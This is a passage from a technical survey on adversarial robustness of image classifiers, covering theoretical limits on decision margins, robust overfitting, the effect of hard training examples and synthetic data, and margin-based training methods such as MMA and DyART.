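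The bound for smooth boundaries also limits the margin that the best classifier can give hard examples. If an input lies at distance $t$ from the Bayes boundary, its distance from the best boundary under attack is at most $t+C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $C$ is some constant. When $t$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the margin can still be somewhat larger than $\varepsilon$, but it can be many times larger only if $C$ is large.

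The theorem covers attacks in any norm, although the norm affects which boundaries count as smooth. Under l-infinity attacks, an axis-aligned square counts as smooth despite its corners. The densities must be continuous, and their sum must be positive everywhere. Near the boundary, the densities must not change too abruptly, and the difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. This last assumption rules out wide regions where the classes are equally likely, since the Bayes boundary could lie anywhere within them.

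An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(D+2)}$ in $D$ dimensions. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, halving the budget would reduce that bound by only 0.02%. The exponents in the new theorem do not depend on the dimension, but the constants do. For smooth boundaries, $C$ grows in proportion to $D$ if the other properties of the data stay the same, so the bound may still be of little use for images.

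Morris and colleagues also prove that the best classifier for a finite sample obeys the same bounds with high probability, if the sample is large enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof requires about $\varepsilon^{-3D/2}$ examples for corners and slightly more than $\varepsilon^{-2D}$ for smooth boundaries, though fewer may be enough. In ten dimensions with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are $10^{15}$ and $10^{20}$ examples. A simpler estimate in the same work shows that having data in every ball of radius $\varepsilon$ takes somewhat more than $\varepsilon^{-D}$ examples, which is still over $10^{10}$ in this case.

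The finite-sample theorem also assumes that both classes have positive density everywhere in the domain. This seems wrong for photographs, because it implies that any picture that could be a cat could also be a truck. The results therefore explain how a budget reshapes the best boundary between overlapping classes, but they don't predict the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network.

### The cost that remains when the distribution is known

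The unavoidable adversarial error depends on how often inputs are ambiguous and how irregular the Bayes boundary is. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) work out this dependence for l2 attacks with radius $r$. They define a classifier's boundary susceptibility as the probability that its prediction changes somewhere within $r$ of a random input, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

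Let $\mathcal E_0$ be the classifier's ordinary error minus that of the Bayes classifier, and let $\mathcal E_r$ be its adversarial error minus the same quantity. With $B_r$ for the susceptibility, they prove that

$$\tfrac12(\mathcal E_0+B_r)\ \le\ \mathcal E_r\ \le\ \mathcal E_0+B_r.$$

For the two bell curves and a threshold at 0, $\mathcal E_0$ is zero. At a radius of 0.5, $B_r$ is 15.7% and $\mathcal E_r$ is 13.6%. The difference is the 2.1% of inputs that lie within 0.5 of the boundary but already on the wrong side, so an attacker doesn't need to move them. Unlike the perimeter penalty, the susceptibility of a given classifier depends only on the boundary and the inputs, not on the labels.

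Two numbers describe the difficulty of the data. The smoothness $\beta$ measures how gradually the probability of the positive class changes along the input direction where it is roughest. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how rare ambiguous inputs are: the share of inputs at which that probability is within $t$ of one half is at most proportional to $t^\alpha$. The smallest value of $\mathcal E_r$ that any method can guarantee for all such data is the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the training set grows. The other has the order

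$$\psi(r)=\begin{cases} r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} & \text{if } \alpha\beta<1,\\ r\log(e/r) & \text{if } \alpha\beta=1 \text{ and } \beta>1,\\ r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and it remains even if the distribution is known exactly. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the exponent is ¾, so an attacker with a sixteenth of the radius still causes an eighth of the additional error. Greater smoothness in the other directions speeds up learning but does not change $\psi$. These are worst cases, and a particular distribution may be much easier.

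The added error can exceed order $r$ because the Bayes classifier may have many small islands, regions where one class is slightly more likely than in the surroundings. A robust classifier must either keep an island, which leaves inputs all along its edges vulnerable, or remove it, which adds ordinary errors.

For example, suppose inputs are evenly spread along a line with density 1. The probability of the positive class is 50% at each edge of an island of width $h$. It rises towards the middle of the island at a rate of 1 per unit of length and falls at the same rate outside. If the attack radius is $r=0.01$, keeping the island exposes 4% of inputs to attack. This raises the error by about 2 percentage points, since the classifier would have been wrong on almost half of those inputs anyway. Removing the island raises the error by $h^2/2$, so removal is better for any island narrower than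 about 0.2, or twenty times the attack radius.

In this case the best classifier misclassifies a group of examples, as the network that Ding and colleagues trained at a large budget appeared to do. These examples are the inputs on the island with positive labels, which the Bayes classifier gets right. Their margins are zero, but they could not have been large anyway, because they are limited to half the island's width.

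A classifier that keeps its ordinary error as low as possible cannot remove many islands. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that when $\alpha\beta<1$ and $\beta\le1$, for some range of attack radii, no method achieves the best rate for both ordinary and adversarial error. The conflict is mild in their one-dimensional example with $\beta=1$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $r=N^{-1/2}$ for $N$ training examples. There, keeping the best ordinary rate multiplies the excess adversarial error by about $N^{1/24}$, which is 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants.

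They also tested a method based on the theory on 569 breast tumours, each described by three measurements rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, its test error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for a neural network trained with PGD. Three measurements are far fewer than the 3,072 colour values in a 32×32 image, and the theory assumes that inputs fill the whole space with a density bounded away from zero.

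### When flat boundaries stop being enough

A budget can be feasible in principle but require a more complicated boundary. In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) look for the budget at which this begins. For each training image, they take as many nearest neighbours from another class as there are input dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A flat boundary can separate an image from that many neighbours unless they are arranged in an exceptional way.

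They then find the shortest l2 perturbation that moves the image into the convex hull of the neighbours, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Once the image is there, no flat boundary can separate it from the neighbours. The threshold $R^*$ is the length of the shortest such perturbation over all images and classes.

| Dataset | Half the smallest l2 distance between classes | $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|
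| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives values of 1.003 and 0.525 for SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the usual l2 budget of 0.5 is just below $R^*$. The l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with l2 lengths of up to 1.74, well above $R^*$, but a perturbation must also point towards the hull to reach the hull.

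The networks' predictions suggest that robust training does produce more complicated boundaries. On CIFAR-10, 132 of the points on the hulls were less than 1.375 from their original images. To give such a point the same class as its original image, a boundary has to bend around the image between its neighbours. Four robust networks gave 79% to 94% of these points the original class, compared with only 50% to 62% for the same architectures after standard training.

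Kienitz and colleagues go further and call $R^*$ the largest feasible budget. Most of the 132 points look like strongly blurred photographs with no recognisable object, so they argue that training a network to give these points their original labels amounts to adding wrong labels. The evidence for this limit is weaker, because the 132 points come from about 450,000 pairs of an image and another class, and adding them to the training set had no measurable effect on test accuracy.

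Adding a larger set of 26,608 points, chosen by comparison with each image's own nearest neighbour, reduced test accuracy when the points kept their original labels, but raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 52.1% to 60.0%. This looks more like the usual tradeoff between accuracy and robustness than a point beyond which training fails. A classifier can still give every CIFAR-10 training image an l2 margin of 1.375, because the nearest-neighbour construction of Yang and colleagues does not need flat boundaries. $R^*$ marks where a simple kind of boundary stops being sufficient, and it depends on the single most difficult image in the dataset.

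### Budgets that change the true class

A budget is too large for an image if it allows perturbations that change what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call the perturbed image an invariance-based adversarial example if people label it differently from the original but the classifier does not. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the length of the shortest perturbation that gives image $x$ a different true class. A classifier that is robust at $x$ up to some $\varepsilon>\varepsilon^*(x)$, and so has a margin above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, must misclassify the image that this perturbation produces.

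To test this on MNIST, they took a digit and searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then changed the digit towards that image as far as the l-infinity budget allowed. Forty people labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labels for an image agreed on a new class.

At a budget of 0.3, people assigned 21 of 100 automatically altered digits to a different class, and at 0.4, they did so for 37. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand at 0.4, people assigned 88% to a different class. Yang and colleagues put the smallest distance between classes in the full MNIST training set at 0.737. Half that distance, about 0.37, is too high an estimate of the possible margin because the dataset contains only centred, tidy digits and not the altered ones that people read differently.

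A proof showed that one network gave at least 87% of test digits their dataset label under every perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, its agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed margins too large for many of these digits.

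Adversarial training had the same effect. Among digits altered by 0.3 that people read as a new class, a network with standard training agreed with people on 33%, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 agreed on none. Agreement fell as the training budget grew. Even networks trained at 0.2 did worse than the standard network on digits altered by 0.3 or more, so adversarial training can make margins too large even at distances beyond the training budget.

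Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain how such networks can still score well on ordinary test data. One feature determines the true class and can withstand changes of up to 0.5. Another matches the class in, say, 95% of the collected examples only because of how people selected them, but it can withstand changes of up to 1. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right on 95% of the test data under any perturbation of 0.99, although perturbations of that size can change the true class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is such a feature because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives large perturbations. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still agreed less often than the network with standard training.

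A classifier can be too invariant to some changes and too sensitive to others. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that in a linear classifier, the largest singular value of the weight matrix determines how much a perturbation can change the output. The smallest singular value and the directions the matrix maps to zero determine which input changes have little or no effect. Since these can vary independently, reducing sensitivity does not ensure that the classifier responds to the changes that matter.

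The evidence is less direct for CIFAR-10, where the usual budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of the MNIST budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which l-infinity perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people about the pictures, and others in which perturbations of 32/255 could turn an image of one class into another. They conclude that defences trained at 32/255 may already be too invariant. The problem seems smaller at 8/255 but not absent, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would reject the original label for about 10% of attacked images.

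No single budget fits even one photograph perfectly, because a norm does not measure whether a change alters what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a perturbation of l2 length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier robust to every perturbation of length 19 would still call the pineapple a goldfinch, while one with a smaller margin might change its answer because of harmless noise. A distance that always ranked pictures of the same class as closer than pictures of other classes would avoid this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification problem.

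## Why margins are smaller on unseen images

An adversarially trained network can keep its decision boundary farther than the perturbation budget from almost all its training images and still leave it close to many new ones. Li and Li (2023) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a budget of 8/255 in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. The network became robust on 99.57% of the training images, but networks trained this way are usually robust on only about half of the test images.

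### Robust only around the training images

Li and Li construct a classifier with exactly this property. They start with a classifier $f_0$ that is accurate but has small margins, and change its answers only within the budget of a training image:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon \text{ for some training image } x_i,\\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If images of different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, these balls don't overlap when their labels differ. The new classifier then correctly labels every perturbation of a training image within the budget and stays accurate on new images. However, a new image outside the balls can still be as close to an error as before.

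A ReLU network can approximate this classifier with roughly $ND$ more weights than $f_0$ needs, where $N$ is the number of training images and $D$ the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the largest networks trained on this dataset have more. Li and Li also prove that for some data, any network robust on new inputs needs exponentially many weights in $D$. This is a worst case, and photographs may require far fewer.

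A network can fit its training images closely and still be robust on new ones. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that infinitely many large networks have both an arbitrarily small adversarial error on the training data and a low one on new data, if the classes are well separated and the data and the budget meet certain conditions. Training could in principle reach one of these networks instead of one like Li and Li's.

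### How little the training balls cover

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a geometric reason why robustness around training points may not extend to new points. They assume that the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface in a space of much higher dimension $d$. A classifier that is robust on all possible data must correctly classify every point within $\varepsilon$ of the surface, a region they call a tube. Adversarial training covers only the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the training points.

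Their theorem uses l2 distance and assumes that the surface has a finite $k$-dimensional volume $V$ and that the $n$ training points lie on it. The budget must also be small enough that every point less than $\varepsilon$ from the surface has a single nearest point on it. The balls then cover at most this fraction of the tube:

$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d-k}{2}+1\big)}{\Gamma\big(\tfrac d2+1\big)}\cdot\frac{n\,\varepsilon^k}{V}\ \approx\ \Big(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\Big)^{k/2}\frac{n\,\varepsilon^k}{V},$$

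where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. With a fixed number of training points, the fraction goes to zero as $d$ grows.

The paper illustrates this with two classes that lie on parallel flat squares, 20 units wide and 2 apart. A grid of 450 training points leaves no point of the squares more than distance 1 from a training point. Even so, with a perturbation budget of 1, the balls of radius 1 around the training points cover at most 35% of the tube, the region within distance 1 of the squares, in 10 dimensions. The limit falls to 3.5% in 100 dimensions and 0.12% in 3,072.

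The coverage is so low because almost all of a high-dimensional tube lies near its outer surface. In 3,072 dimensions, half of its volume is more than 0.9997 away from the squares. A ball of radius 1 centred on a square reaches a point that far out only if the ball's centre is within about 0.02 of the spot on the square nearest that point. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) concludes that the attack used in training cannot search most of the tube.

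Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on the 450 points with PGD at a budget of 1, then attacked test points placed as far as possible from the training points. Perturbations shorter than 1 fooled the networks, and the length needed fell as the number of dimensions grew. Networks trained on 6,498 points were more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using the original 450. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that for $k$-dimensional squares, a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls can need at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples as nearest neighbours, or 1,024 times as many for $k=20$.

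The theorem shows where training guarantees the right answer, but a network can also be right elsewhere. In this example, a flat boundary halfway between the squares would be right throughout the tube, and even a linear classifier could learn it. The networks' small margins therefore come from how they classified the space between training points. The advantage of nearest neighbours is less clear on real images. On MNIST, attacks designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it but not an adversarially trained network.

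A second geometric argument does not depend on the training points. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for synthetic high-dimensional data, any classifier's error rate limits the average distance from a data point to the nearest misclassified point. If a classifier errs on 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, that average distance is only about 0.1, even if all the errors lie together in one cap. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart. A classifier can therefore have both a low error rate on new data and small margins almost everywhere, though photographs may not be spread out like points on a sphere.

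### Robust overfitting

In standard training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on new images can decline during adversarial training, which they call robust overfitting. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and divided the learning rate, which scales each weight update, by ten after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on the test images rose sharply after the first drop in learning rate and peaked at 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling.

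The difference between clean and robust accuracy shows how the margins changed. Each cell in the table gives the figure from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy, followed by the figure from the end of training.

| Data and l-infinity budget | Misclassified | Correct, margin within the budget | Margin beyond the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.9% → 13.4% | 29.3% → 38.0% | 56.8% → 48.6% |
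| SVHN, 8/255 | 10.2% → 10.0% | 28.8% → 35.6% | 61.0% → 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 47.3% → 45.9% | 24.6% → 32.7% | 28.1% → 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.0% → 50.5% | 25.7% → 35.0% | 37.3% → 14.5% |

On the first three datasets, longer training slightly improved clean accuracy on new images but increased the share of small positive margins by 7 to 9 percentage points. On ImageNet many images also became misclassified, but the final results varied widely between epochs. All these figures come from PGD with ten steps or fewer, so a stronger attack would probably find more small margins.

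Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of an 18-layer network that was most robust on them. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best version at any epoch. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training also matched TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the network's output within the budget. Some of the apparent progress from newer methods therefore came from the choice of when to stop training.

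Other remedies helped less on their own. Penalties on large weights left the same network at 47% robust accuracy or below at the end of training. Masking out patches of the training images or blending pairs of them left it at about 51%. Larger networks reached higher peak accuracy, but it still declined afterwards. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but didn't prevent it.

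*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) connects the decline to the budget $\varepsilon$ by bounding how much the trained network can depend on any single training example. The results suggest that after many steps $T$, robust accuracy on new data falls as the budget grows, at a rate between $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ and $\varepsilon T$. This is consistent with the benefit of early stopping, but the bounds do not predict when the decline begins.

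Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, compared the most robust version of a CIFAR-10 network with the final one. The final network classified attacked training images much more confidently, and its predictions differed more between attacked training images and attacked test images. They argue that by the end of training, the training attacks no longer produce images as difficult as those the network faces in testing. Their method, which generates less certain training examples, reduced robust overfitting. This supports their explanation, although less certain examples could also help by restraining fitting in general.

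### When the attack hides the useful feature

Adversarial training can make even a linear classifier less robust on new points. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) study data in which only the first of $d$ coordinates depends on the class. This coordinate is $r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the rest are random noise. The attacker may change only the first coordinate. A classifier that uses this coordinate alone is robust at every budget below $r/2$.

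With fewer training points than noise coordinates, however, a classifier can also separate the training points by their noise. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so some direction $\theta$ gives every training point the right sign. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that the noise alone allows on the training points. If the noise has standard deviation 1, $\gamma$ is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ points. Training at a budget $\varepsilon$ then leads to weights in the direction

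$$w\ \propto\ \Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon,\ \gamma\,\theta\Big).$$

The attack moves each training point towards the boundary by $\varepsilon$ along the informative coordinate, which makes that coordinate less useful. It leaves the noise unchanged, so with a larger $\varepsilon$ the classifier relies less on the informative coordinate and more on the noise. The $\ell_2$ attacks in the earlier theorems do not have this effect, because they lower the score by the same amount whatever the direction of $w$.

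Dividing the score by the first weight gives the margin against this attacker. For the closest training point, this margin is $\tfrac r2+\gamma^2/(\tfrac r2-\varepsilon)$. For new points, the noise is as likely to lower the margin as to raise it, so their margins average $\tfrac r2$, with a standard deviation of $\gamma/(\tfrac r2-\varepsilon)$. The table uses $r=12$, 1,000 dimensions and 50 training points, so $\gamma$ is about 4.5.

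| Training budget | Smallest margin on training points | Distance of new points to the boundary | New points misclassified | New points correct, margin up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 | 6 ± 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 11 | 6 ± 1.1 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 6 ± 2.2 | 0.4% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 26 | 6 ± 4.5 | 9.0% | 23.8% |

As the training budget grows, the margins of the training points nearly triple, while more new points fall near or beyond the boundary. Clarysse and colleagues prove that in this setting, adversarial error strictly increases with the training budget for every test budget below $r/2$. The result also holds for attacks with a small l1 budget, which in effect apply the whole budget to the informative coordinate.

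The same effect appeared in photographs from Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto varied backgrounds. The attacker could brighten or darken only the bird, by up to 0.3. For a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and trained on 20 images, adversarial error rose as the training budget grew. Adversarial training hurt with fewer than about 200 images and helped with more. Motion blur on the bird gave a similar pattern, as did black 2-by-2 masks on small subsets of CIFAR-10.

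On Waterbirds, though, the increase came from ordinary errors on unattacked images. These errors rose by more than the slight fall in the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change. The experiment therefore supports the claim that adversarial training can reduce robustness when data are scarce, but it does not support the claim that small positive margins are the cause. Its attacks also target the object, unlike the usual l-infinity attack, which may change every pixel.

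Li and Li prove a related result for a two-layer convolutional network. Each of their images has one patch that shows the class and several patches of noise, and the attack can remove almost all of the class signal but none of the noise. The network first learns the signal well enough to classify unattacked images. The attack leaves so little signal that the network then learns mostly from the noise, which is different in every training image. The trained network has almost no clean error, and almost no adversarial error on the training data, but its adversarial error on new data is at least about 50%.

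In the simulation, the network reached 100% clean and robust accuracy on its 20 training examples, but on new examples it had 98.5% clean and 17.5% robust accuracy. However, the attack was exactly as large as the signal, so it could make the two classes look the same, and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy. The simulation clearly shows memorisation, but it doesn't show that a better solution was available. The usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is well below the separation between classes.

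### Hard training examples

Some training images may cause more memorisation than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often networks misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy began to rise on the hardest 10,000 training images and fall on the test images. It hardly changed on the easiest 10,000 training images. During robust overfitting, therefore, the network is still learning mostly hard images.

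Their toy model has two kinds of example. Normal examples have one robust feature, which survives the attack and has average value $\eta$ in favour of the correct class, and many weaker features that do not. Hard examples have a memorisation feature in place of the robust one. It is as strong as the robust feature during training but too weak to survive an attack on new examples. Adversarial training on $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples gives the robust feature a weight proportional to $m$, the memorisation feature a weight proportional to $n$, and the other features no weight.

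Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy on new examples, both normal and hard, falls as $n$ grows. Clean accuracy falls on normal examples but rises on hard ones. The result for normal examples depends on the classifier's constant term, or bias. The memorisation feature is zero for these examples, so hard training examples affect them only by shrinking the robust feature's weight relative to the bias. With $\eta=2$, a budget of 1 and a bias of 0.5, robust accuracy on normal examples is 81.2% when a tenth of the training examples are hard and 78.6% when half are. Without a bias, it is 84.1% in both cases. The two classes are symmetric in this model, so the best bias is zero.

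The evidence from real images is stronger. Removing the hardest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from training raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, even though it left a fifth less training data. Clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. The share of test images classified correctly but with margins within the perturbation budget, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, therefore fell from 35.4% to 31.3%. Removing the easiest 10,000 images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

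Networks could reach 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when training included them, but almost 0% when it did not. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of memorisation, though the images were ranked as hard because networks often misclassified them, so low accuracy on them when held out is partly expected. A more independent test used networks trained on only 10,000 images, either the easiest or the hardest. Standard training reached about 78% clean accuracy with either set. Adversarial training reached 39.6% robust accuracy with the easiest images but only 8.7% with the hardest, which is worse than guessing.

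Removing hard images also discards useful information, and the best number to remove depends on the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore keep them but soften their labels, giving harder images a lower target probability for the correct class. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 under an adaptive attack stronger than PGD.

| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | Hardest 10% removed | Labels softened by difficulty |
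|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 34.75% |

Softened labels changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Softening all labels by the same average amount improved robustness much less and reduced it on STL-10, a small set of photographs, so the benefit depends on which images the method targets. The measured gain also depends heavily on the attack. On SVHN, softened labels appeared to raise robust accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 76.5%, more than three times the gain under the stronger attack.

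### More images and more computation

With more training images, the gaps between them are smaller and memorising any one image helps less. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite an analysis of Gaussian classes in which robust learning can need about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that would be a factor of 55, ignoring constants. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs labelled by a standard classifier, and the best robust accuracy of their 18-layer network rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Robust overfitting was no longer severe, although robust accuracy still varied a lot between epochs.

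Generated images can extend the data much further. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. In almost all the runs behind their scaling laws, the network saw each image only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise individual images. They fitted the test loss with

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

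where $N$ is now the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, measured by how closely the statistics of the synthetic images match those of real ones.

According to the fit, the number of weights and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. The previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59%. Another network reached 71.7% without training on any real photographs.

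At $10^{25}$ operations, thousands of times what the paper's best network used, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61 with images from one of the better generators. Unlimited computation and images of the same quality would reduce the loss only to 0.56. Perfect synthetic images would reduce it from 0.61 to 0.53 without additional computation. These numbers are rough, since a simpler formula predicts 0.50 for the same generator at $10^{25}$ operations. The loss also combines clean and adversarial performance, so it does not measure margins directly.

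Part of the remaining loss may come from attacked images that no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 such images among the 2,629 that fooled their best network. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so it still misclassifies about a fifth of the images whose labels remain valid.

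## Training methods that fit the budget to each example

If small margins come from using one budget for every image, fitting the budget to each image should leave fewer small margins. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and their results are a test of this explanation. The most useful measure is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly but with a margin of 8/255 or less.

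### MMA: training at the nearest boundary point

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), the method of Ding and colleagues, follows from their theorem that a successful training step enlarges a margin when the budget equals it. MMA therefore uses each image's current margin as its budget. Its objective is to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{correct } i}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{\text{wrong } j}L(x_j,y_j),$$

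where $d$ is the margin, $L$ the ordinary loss and $\beta$ a constant. Images with margins above the limit $d_{\max}$ contribute nothing, and misclassified images receive standard training until the network gets them right.

Each training step has five parts:

1. The network classifies the unperturbed images in the batch.
2. PGD attacks each correctly classified image, using the last estimate of its margin as the budget.
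3. A search along the direction that PGD found locates the point where the correct class has a probability of one half. The distance to this point is the new estimate of the margin.
4. If the distance is below $d_{\max}$, the point joins the batch.
5. The weight update lowers the cross-entropy on the misclassified images, on the new boundary points (with weight 2/3) and on the unperturbed correct images (with weight 1/3).

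Training includes unperturbed, correctly classified images because, without them, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. Even with them, the search follows only one direction. If the nearest boundary point lies in another direction, the update pushes back the wrong part of the boundary, and the theorem does not guarantee a larger margin.

### Where the extra margin went

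The table compares MMA at a limit of 32/255 (MMA-32) with two fixed-budget methods, PGD training (at 8/255 and 16/255) and TRADES. The figures come from Ding and colleagues' combined PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, and the average margins are estimated from the robustness curves.

| | PGD-8 | PGD-16 | MMA-32 | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 14.9% | 31.1% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| Correct, margin up to 4/255 | 17.4% | 10.9% | 19.5% | 14.0% |
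| Correct, margin from 4/255 to 8/255 | 21.3% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 18.0% |
| Margin above 8/255 | 46.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| Margin above 16/255 | 12.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% | 18.2% |
| Average margin | 8.1/255 | 8.8/255 | 8.9/255 | 9.3/255 |

MMA-32 has a larger average margin than PGD-8 at almost the same clean accuracy, but also more correctly classified images within 4/255 of the boundary. The gain in average margin comes mostly from images whose margins were already beyond 8/255.

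The objective allows this because it weights every unit of margin below $d_{\max}$ equally. If a step raises one image's margin from 10/255 to 15/255 and lowers another's from 5/255 to 1/255, the objective improves, although the second image is now almost on the boundary.

TRADES has the largest average margin in the table and fewer small positive margins than MMA-32 or PGD-8, despite its fixed budget. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it, so some of its lead may come from its architecture or training settings.

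MMA's clearest advantage is that it is less sensitive to its setting, $d_{\max}$, than PGD training is to its budget. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered MMA's clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4%, while PGD training collapsed when its budget rose to 24/255.

### DyART: giving small margins priority

Xu and colleagues designed dynamics-aware robust training (DyART) to avoid trades like the one above. It assigns each margin $d$ a cost,

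$$h(d)=\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha d}\ \text{ if } d<r_0,\qquad h(d)=0\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

which falls fastest when $d$ is small. The gradient of this cost follows from their formula for the speed of the boundary:

$$\nabla_\theta h(d)=\frac{h'(d)}{\|\nabla_x g(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}\,\nabla_\theta g(\hat x,\theta),$$

where $g$ is the logit margin and $\hat x$ the nearest boundary point. MMA omits the division by the slope $\|\nabla_x g\|_q$. If the slope is 10 at one image's boundary point and 100 at another's, the same change in the logits moves the boundary ten times as far from the first image. Apart from the factor $h'(d)$, DyART therefore gives that image ten times the weight, while MMA weights both equally.

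Finding $\hat x$ exactly is expensive, because FAB has to approximate the boundary with every rival class at each iteration. DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth version:

$$g_\beta(x)=f_y(x)-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\beta f_j(x)}.$$

The points where $g_\beta=0$ form a soft boundary, which is never farther from a correctly classified image than the true boundary is. A larger $\beta$ brings the two boundaries closer. If nine rival classes have equal logits, the true boundary is where the correct class has a probability of 10%. DyART's soft boundary, with $\beta=5$, is at about 15%, and MMA's is at 50%.

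DyART starts with ten epochs of standard training because it can only enlarge the margins of images that are already on the right side of the soft boundary. It then minimises the sum of cross-entropy on all unperturbed images and 1,000 times the average margin loss.

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set $\alpha=3$ and $r_0=16/255$. If margins are on the same 0-to-1 scale as $r_0$, these settings give small margins only weak priority, because the cost function is only about 1.2 times as steep at a margin of zero as at 16/255. DyART would still make the trade in the example above, though it would not with $\alpha=10$. Much of DyART's benefit may therefore come from its more accurate margin gradient.

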